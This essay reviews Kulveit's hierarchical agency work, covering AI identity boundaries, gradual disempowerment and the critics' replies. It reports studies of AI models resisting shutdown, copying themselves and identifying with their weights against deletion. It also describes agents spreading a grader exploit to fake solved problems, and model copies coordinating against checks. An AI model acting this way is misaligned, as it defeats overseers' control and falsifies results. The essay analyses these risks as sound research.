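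However, the KL divergence is safe here because of which outcome gets its best score, and other formulas lack that advantage. "Maximise the total satisfaction that the parts report" can be just as exact, but the best score might go to a mind whose parts have learned to report bliss. A formula for kindness would also need someone to identify the parts and measure what they want. If a trained model did the measuring, what it counts as a want could drift under pressure, just as the meaning of a word can. In a related example, Ngo notes that reward is well defined while an AI is in training, but there is no clear way to extend "get high reward" to situations where nobody is giving any.

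Mathematics still has an advantage, because people can sometimes prove what scores best under a formula, and nobody can do that for a sentence. Nobody knows whether any formula for kindness gives its best score to behaviour that is actually kind. The other half of Kulveit's argument, that words drift in meaning, could be tested now. Researchers could train a model far longer than usual to satisfy a written definition of honesty, then have people check whether its judgements of honesty had changed.

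### Whether minds have subagents

One critic of the 2024 post thinks that treating a human mind as several agents is a very poor model, and that the idea appeals much more to computer scientists than to neuroscientists. The critic thinks the first human-level AIs will likewise have components with different abilities and tendencies that aren't worth calling agents. Filan also said he wasn't sure he accepted the multi-agent picture. A simpler account is that desires change with circumstances. A thirsty person stops wanting to drink after drinking, and explaining this doesn't require a separate part that wanted to drink. Eva may be one agent who likes company more when she has an invitation.

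A neural network is also easy to interpret as a group of subagents. A commenter on ACS's 2022 announcement considered a three-layer network that learns from reward. One can call it a single agent or three agents that pass messages to each other, and the training is identical either way. The choice of description starts to matter if the layers specialise, for example if training adjusts one layer only when the model helps people and another only when it manipulates them. The layers would then have different values, and the model's behaviour would be a compromise between them. The commenter believes that real networks specialise to some extent, in a much messier way, and that inner conflict is therefore normal in complex systems trained on rewards. Researchers would have to look inside trained models to check this claim.

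If the critic is right, Kulveit can still raise the self-unalignment problem, because the toy model allows for parts that are not agents, and Eva's three AIs still disagree if her wants are mere dispositions. But he could no longer treat a single mind as a case of hierarchical agency, because its parts would not be agents. Being kind to the parts would also make little sense if they are dispositions like thirst. The theory might still work for firms and states, but it would be less plausible that an AI could use the same mathematics to decide what to do about a person's mixed feelings.

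### Where one AI ends and another begins

A person's conflicting wants clearly belong to one body, but Kulveit argues in *The Pando Problem* (2025) that AI has no equally clear boundary. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Each trunk can be cut down separately, but the grove is also a single organism, by some estimates the largest on Earth. Similarly, "the AI" could mean one conversation, the trained network behind many conversations, or a family of models that keeps its name and character through updates. It could also mean a character that developers might recreate in a different network, or a loose collective of AIs with similar training.

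The answer matters for safety plans in which AIs check or compete with each other, because game theory's predictions depend on who the players are. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. A real fight is almost impossible, because the same brain knows what both hands are about to do. Two copies of a model might similarly cooperate when their developers expect them to compete. The analogy overstates the problem, because copies in separate conversations don't share their current thoughts. But each copy can predict the other's general habits from its own, which may be enough for them to coordinate without communicating. Kulveit advises asking whether a safety argument still holds under a different view of what the individual is.

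*The Artificial Self*, a March 2026 paper by Douglas, Kulveit and others, builds on this, arguing that an AI's behaviour can depend on what it identifies with. An AI that identifies with its weights, the numbers set during training, may resist their deletion. One that identifies with a character might accept new weights but try to get its conversations into the next model's training data. The AI's situation matters too. A person can end an attempt at manipulation by refusing, but a chatbot's user can often rewind the conversation and try again on a version that remembers nothing, so an AI may do better by following fixed policies than by explaining its refusals. Douglas and colleagues report that telling a model to adopt a different coherent identity can change its actions as much as giving it different goals.

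A separate experiment, *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?* (2026), also found that self-description affects behaviour. The experimenters trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 600 examples in which it claimed to be AGI, an AI with general human-level ability, mixed with 600 ordinary ones. Another model then gave it real tools and tried to draw out behaviour such as resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The training shifted GPT-4.1's behaviour broadly compared with a matched control. There were only 20 transcripts per model, so the result is better evidence that an effect exists than of its size. The experiment also concerns what kind of thing the AI takes itself to be, rather than where it draws its boundary.

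Douglas and colleagues also tested which identities models prefer to keep. They put an identity in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, then showed the model seven identities and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how much it would like to switch to each. One option, which described the model as its weights but contradicted itself, came last by a wide margin. Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 all gave it the lowest possible score. The researchers suggest that a coherent identity is more useful to a system that works by prediction.

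This design made the contradictions easy to spot, because the list also included the coherent version of the same identity. So a follow-up used contradictory versions of six identities and never showed a model both versions of the same one. It collected 29,400 ratings from Grok 4.3, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. Every coherent identity still had a higher average rating than its contradictory version. But when the contradictory identity was in the system prompt, it received the highest average rating in 36 of 48 set-ups and the second highest in the other 12.

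Most of this loyalty came from GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, which preferred their assigned identity in every set-up. GPT-4o rarely mentioned any contradiction, while Grok criticised the contradictions in other identities and overlooked its own. The results may show little more than deference to system prompts, and they are based on ratings rather than actions. Still, a developer who writes conflicting instructions cannot count on the model to object. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions in its assigned identity, but it had been given no rule for interpreting them. Sometimes it decided that they were productive tensions, and sometimes that someone had planted them. In the second case, it ignored the contradictory sentences and kept the rest.

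## Firms and states that run on AI: multipolar futures and gradual disempowerment

Kulveit also expects hierarchical agency to matter in a world where firms and states do much of their thinking with AI. His 2024 post barely discusses this idea, but it appears in the 2022 announcement of the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) and in his May 2024 interview with Filan. He and others developed the scenario in a 2025 paper that relies much less on hierarchical agency.

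### Alignment interfaces

The 2022 announcement introduces the "alignment interface", the boundary between two systems with different goals, such as an AI and its developers, or AI companies and governments. Researchers often study one interface and assume that the problems at the others are separate, or that the first powerful AI will solve them. ACS thinks there is a substantial chance that the problems interact strongly. For example, if a political party owns a very persuasive AI, voters may be worse off because the AI does exactly what the party wants.

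ACS also wants to study AI "ecosystems", in which many AIs differ in power and specialisation and none can take over. One worry is that patterns of interaction among these AIs might start to behave as if they had goals that no developer gave to any single AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that the problem of aligning one AI with its developers is far harder and more lethal than the other problems, and has almost nothing in common with them. He argued that stopping an employee from selling the code takes different skills from building a very capable system that doesn't kill everyone, and he saw no plan for building such a system. He suspected that people were turning to problems that looked easier, then drawing a neat diagram to connect them to the hard one. He allowed that good governance could help the world use a technical breakthrough if one came.

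Kulveit replied that his real disagreement with Yudkowsky is about continuity. He reads Yudkowsky as drawing a sharp line between AIs too weak to help with alignment and AIs strong enough to kill everyone. Kulveit expects mostly gradual change, with politics and daily life becoming strange well before any AI can overpower humanity. He thinks the most powerful AI would still be much weaker than the rest of the world, which would fight back against a takeover. He admitted that if he shared Yudkowsky's assumptions, he would be much more pessimistic about both his own work and humanity's prospects.

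One commenter who had reacted much like Yudkowsky said that continuity was not the crux. Another complained that Kulveit had bundled several claims under that word, including that progress will be slow and that some AIs will be weak enough to be safe but able to help with alignment. Both commenters seem right. Slow progress gives people more time, but it doesn't make the technical problem easier or show that work on governments helps solve it. It does support a narrower claim that Kulveit's scenario depends on, that firms and states will still hold power while AI is changing them.

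### How people could lose bargaining power

Kulveit told Filan that institutions treat people well partly because they run on human brains. A firm has a practical reason to be fairly nice to its staff, since mistreating them risks losing the people who do its thinking. But firms already do some of their information processing on spreadsheets, and Kulveit sees no reason why they couldn't gradually move more of it to AI. The firm would still pursue a strategy, and outsiders could still predict its behavior by treating it as an agent. But its people would be less useful to it, and Kulveit expects that by default it would treat them worse as a result.

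Suppose an insurer employs a thousand people to settle claims, and a strike would stop the business. Once AI settles 95% of the claims, a strike would delay only the other 5%. The insurer may have the same name, owners and plans as before, but its staff can no longer gain much by threatening to strike.

Kulveit compares this with countries rich in oil or diamonds, which he expects to be less democratic on average because the state depends less on its people. Filan pointed out that Norway has plenty of oil and Australia has large mines, yet both are democracies. Kulveit answered that such countries typically had decent institutions first, and that he expects only a correlation.

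This is a fair defence of the correlation, but it weakens the forecast. Today's democracies would also get powerful AI after they had built their institutions, so on his account they should turn out more like Norway. A better answer is that oil replaced only part of what the Norwegian state needs from its people. Norwegians still staff the army, the courts and the ministries, and most work outside the oil industry. AI might eventually do those jobs too. No oil state has been able to manage without people, so the comparison can suggest the direction of the effect but is little help in estimating its size.

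### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025; a version was published later that year at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend this reasoning to society as a whole. They call a social system aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, and they think two things keep economies, cultures and states roughly aligned. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, which limits how far they can stray from human needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. The dependence can disappear without any AI seeking power,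 because ordinary incentives to use AI are enough.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest, but AI may compete with people at nearly everything. Firms that insist on close human oversight would lose to faster rivals. People would also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would speed up the change. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete, so years of good pay would not mean that workers were safe.

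The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

In the paper's argument about culture, ideas and customs spread from one host to another. A belief that badly harmed the communities that held it used to disappear with them, which limited how destructive a culture could become. If AIs can also create and pass on culture, an idea could thrive while its human followers suffer. The paper's small early example is Sydney, Microsoft's erratic chatbot. Stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and Llama 3.1, a model from another company, falls into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting.

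Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need pushed governments to fund schools and extend political rights. Soldiers can also refuse orders, and citizens can revolt as a last resort. A government that was funded by taxes on AI profits and had automated its police would face much less of this pressure. Elections might continue while politicians increasingly asked AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law said.

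Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy system can't be relied on to repair a failing one. For example, the state could tax AI companies and support everyone who had lost their wages, but this would only shift the burden to the state. Citizens who live on state payments no longer fund the government, so the government gains leverage at their expense. A failing system can also damage the others. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence laws and public attitudes, and AI companies have similar reasons to do so.

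The proposed remedies begin with tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AIs make. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, or tax AI revenue and use it to subsidise human participation. AI delegates could also argue for people's interests. Kulveit and colleagues see limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more profit it costs them, and countries with strict rules may fall behind the rest. In the long run they want research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to preserve human values and agency in a civilisation of interacting people and AIs. The idea is still largely undeveloped, and they acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

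*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people must have lost meaningful influence, and they must have no realistic way to get it back. Dependence on AI does not establish either. The argument that people will become less useful mainly supports the first condition. For the second, Kulveit and colleagues have to show that the economy, culture and the state would fail together, because if one still worked, people could use it to repair the others.

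### Whether everyone would lose power

Tom Davidson's *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025) accepts the point about culture losing its old limits, but not the main conclusion. Davidson thinks that in the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment, either the AI is misaligned or a small group of people ends up with the power. If wages disappear, humans still own the companies by default. They can have AIs invest for them, and their money lets them decide which culture sells. Davidson also can't see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would all lose power if honest AI advisers were warning them, since so few people would have to coordinate. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

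Kulveit answered that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so people who live on investments depend more on the state. Davidson replied that property already depends completely on the state. A defender of the paper then pointed out that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This is a good answer for people with modest savings, but it doesn't show that the richest owners would lose power too.

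Kulveit argued that leaders can keep formal authority after losing real power. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king has little say in how the money is spent. Another reader objected that kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and later kings gave up powers partly because they knew what might happen if they refused. The objection is strong because this history looks more like a forcible takeover than a gradual one.

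Kulveit's other reply uses the idea of hierarchical agency. He doesn't believe a few dozen people control large states and corporations, and he thinks the person nominally in charge is often more like the institution's servant. He therefore expects a government's AIs to serve the state's interests rather than the president's. AIs that served the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to resist that. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't see their own loss of power coming and change the AIs' goals.

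If a state is only a tool of its leaders, AIs that obey the state also obey its leaders, and power concentrates as Davidson predicts. But if the state is a superagent with aims that none of its members fully share, its AIs could pursue those aims while leaders and citizens both lose influence. Lee and colleagues' theorem about vertical conflict covers part of this second case, but their model can't represent a state with a goal that none of its members have.

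Ordinary models of bargaining are enough to argue that most people would lose influence, because workers whom nobody needs cannot demand much. Hierarchical agency matters for the stronger claim that even the leaders would lose influence, and for the remedy. If a state no longer needs its citizens, somebody has to specify what treating them well means, and Kulveit wants a theory that can do this.

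Some critics would instead give every person an aligned AI representative. One sceptic asked whether firms and states would have them too, and how capable those would be. A citizen with one modest AI might face a government with tens of thousands of better ones, which might persuade the citizen's AI to change its position.

### Whether people would resist

Davidson also argues that a gradual process gives people time to understand the problem and respond, perhaps with help from AI. *Memetic Capture* (2026) disputes this for culture. People can in principle recognise that they have lost economic or political power, but culture shapes what they want, so they may experience a cultural loss as a change in their own tastes. This is plausible but very hard to test, because people who freely changed their minds would be just as content. The same difficulty arises with the cult member who sincerely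 approves of the cult.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that the scenario treats technology as the main actor and people as onlookers, and that it includes feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička expects more conflict of this kind, possibly between "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the industry and "anti-AI radicals" who have lost theirs. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths, because their institutions differ.

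Kulveit calls a sudden social upheaval caused by the expectation of very advanced AI a "social singularity". It could come before the technology and even prevent it. In that case, warnings like *Gradual Disempowerment* might help prevent what they predict.

Jedlička is right that the step from a strong incentive to a "global and permanent" loss needs more argument. But his charge of passivity goes a little too far, since the paper proposes countermeasures and explains why they might fail. His examples also fit the paper's mechanism quite well. Screenwriters could bargain because the studios still needed scripts, and a strike by people whose work nobody needs would achieve much less. So resistance probably has its best chance early, while institutions still depend on the people resisting. Jedlička accepts that suppressed revolts can strengthen the existing order, and that gradual disempowerment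 could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it. He does not specify the conditions under which resistance would succeed.

### Evidence from current AI

Anthropic expects some institutions to combine people and AI, and others to consist only of AI agents where agents are faster or cheaper. It also thinks that agents may interact with each other more than people interact with agents or with one another, before anyone understands how to make interactions between agents go well. Kulveit's argument is about employees losing bargaining power, and this forecast doesn't show that they have already lost any.

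Tests of groups of agents bear more directly on the claim that alignment problems interact. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a test in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical problems. The agents had correctly solved 37 in about an hour when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. According to the technology site tbreak, about 24% of the agents objected by auditing fake proofs, warning others and filing complaints, but they could not stop the cheating because they had no means of enforcement.

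The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* urges caution about a related case, in which agents shared exploits on a message board. Agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they led each other to cheat. Google DeepMind's test is better evidence that agents influence each other, because according to Import AI some were reluctant at first and adopted the trick under competitive pressure. Both cases suggest that testing agents one at a time can miss how they will behave together. Neither shows that automated firms would drift away from human interests over years, since the agents had short tasks and no customers, owners or laws.

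In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in ordinary use of AI. Their co-authors include Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a user might form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements to the AI or let it make decisions that depend on the user's own values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some users asked for ready-to-send romantic messages over dozens of exchanges and seemed to send them unchanged. A few users, including one who wrote "it wasn't me", later regretted sending messages the AI had drafted.

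In conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This may reflect a change in who gives feedback or in how much people trust AI. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

This is also a different kind of disempowerment from the one Kulveit worries about. A person could think clearly and act on their own values in every conversation, and still have no influence over an economy that didn't need them. Sharma and colleagues suggest the two may be connected, because teams of people and AIs will probably compete with people before AIs do so directly, and such teams might win even if their work no longer expresses their human members' values. Users gave a thumbs-up to the worrying conversations more often than to the average one. Companies that train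 AI on such ratings could therefore encourage the problem, although users might judge the same conversations differently a year later.
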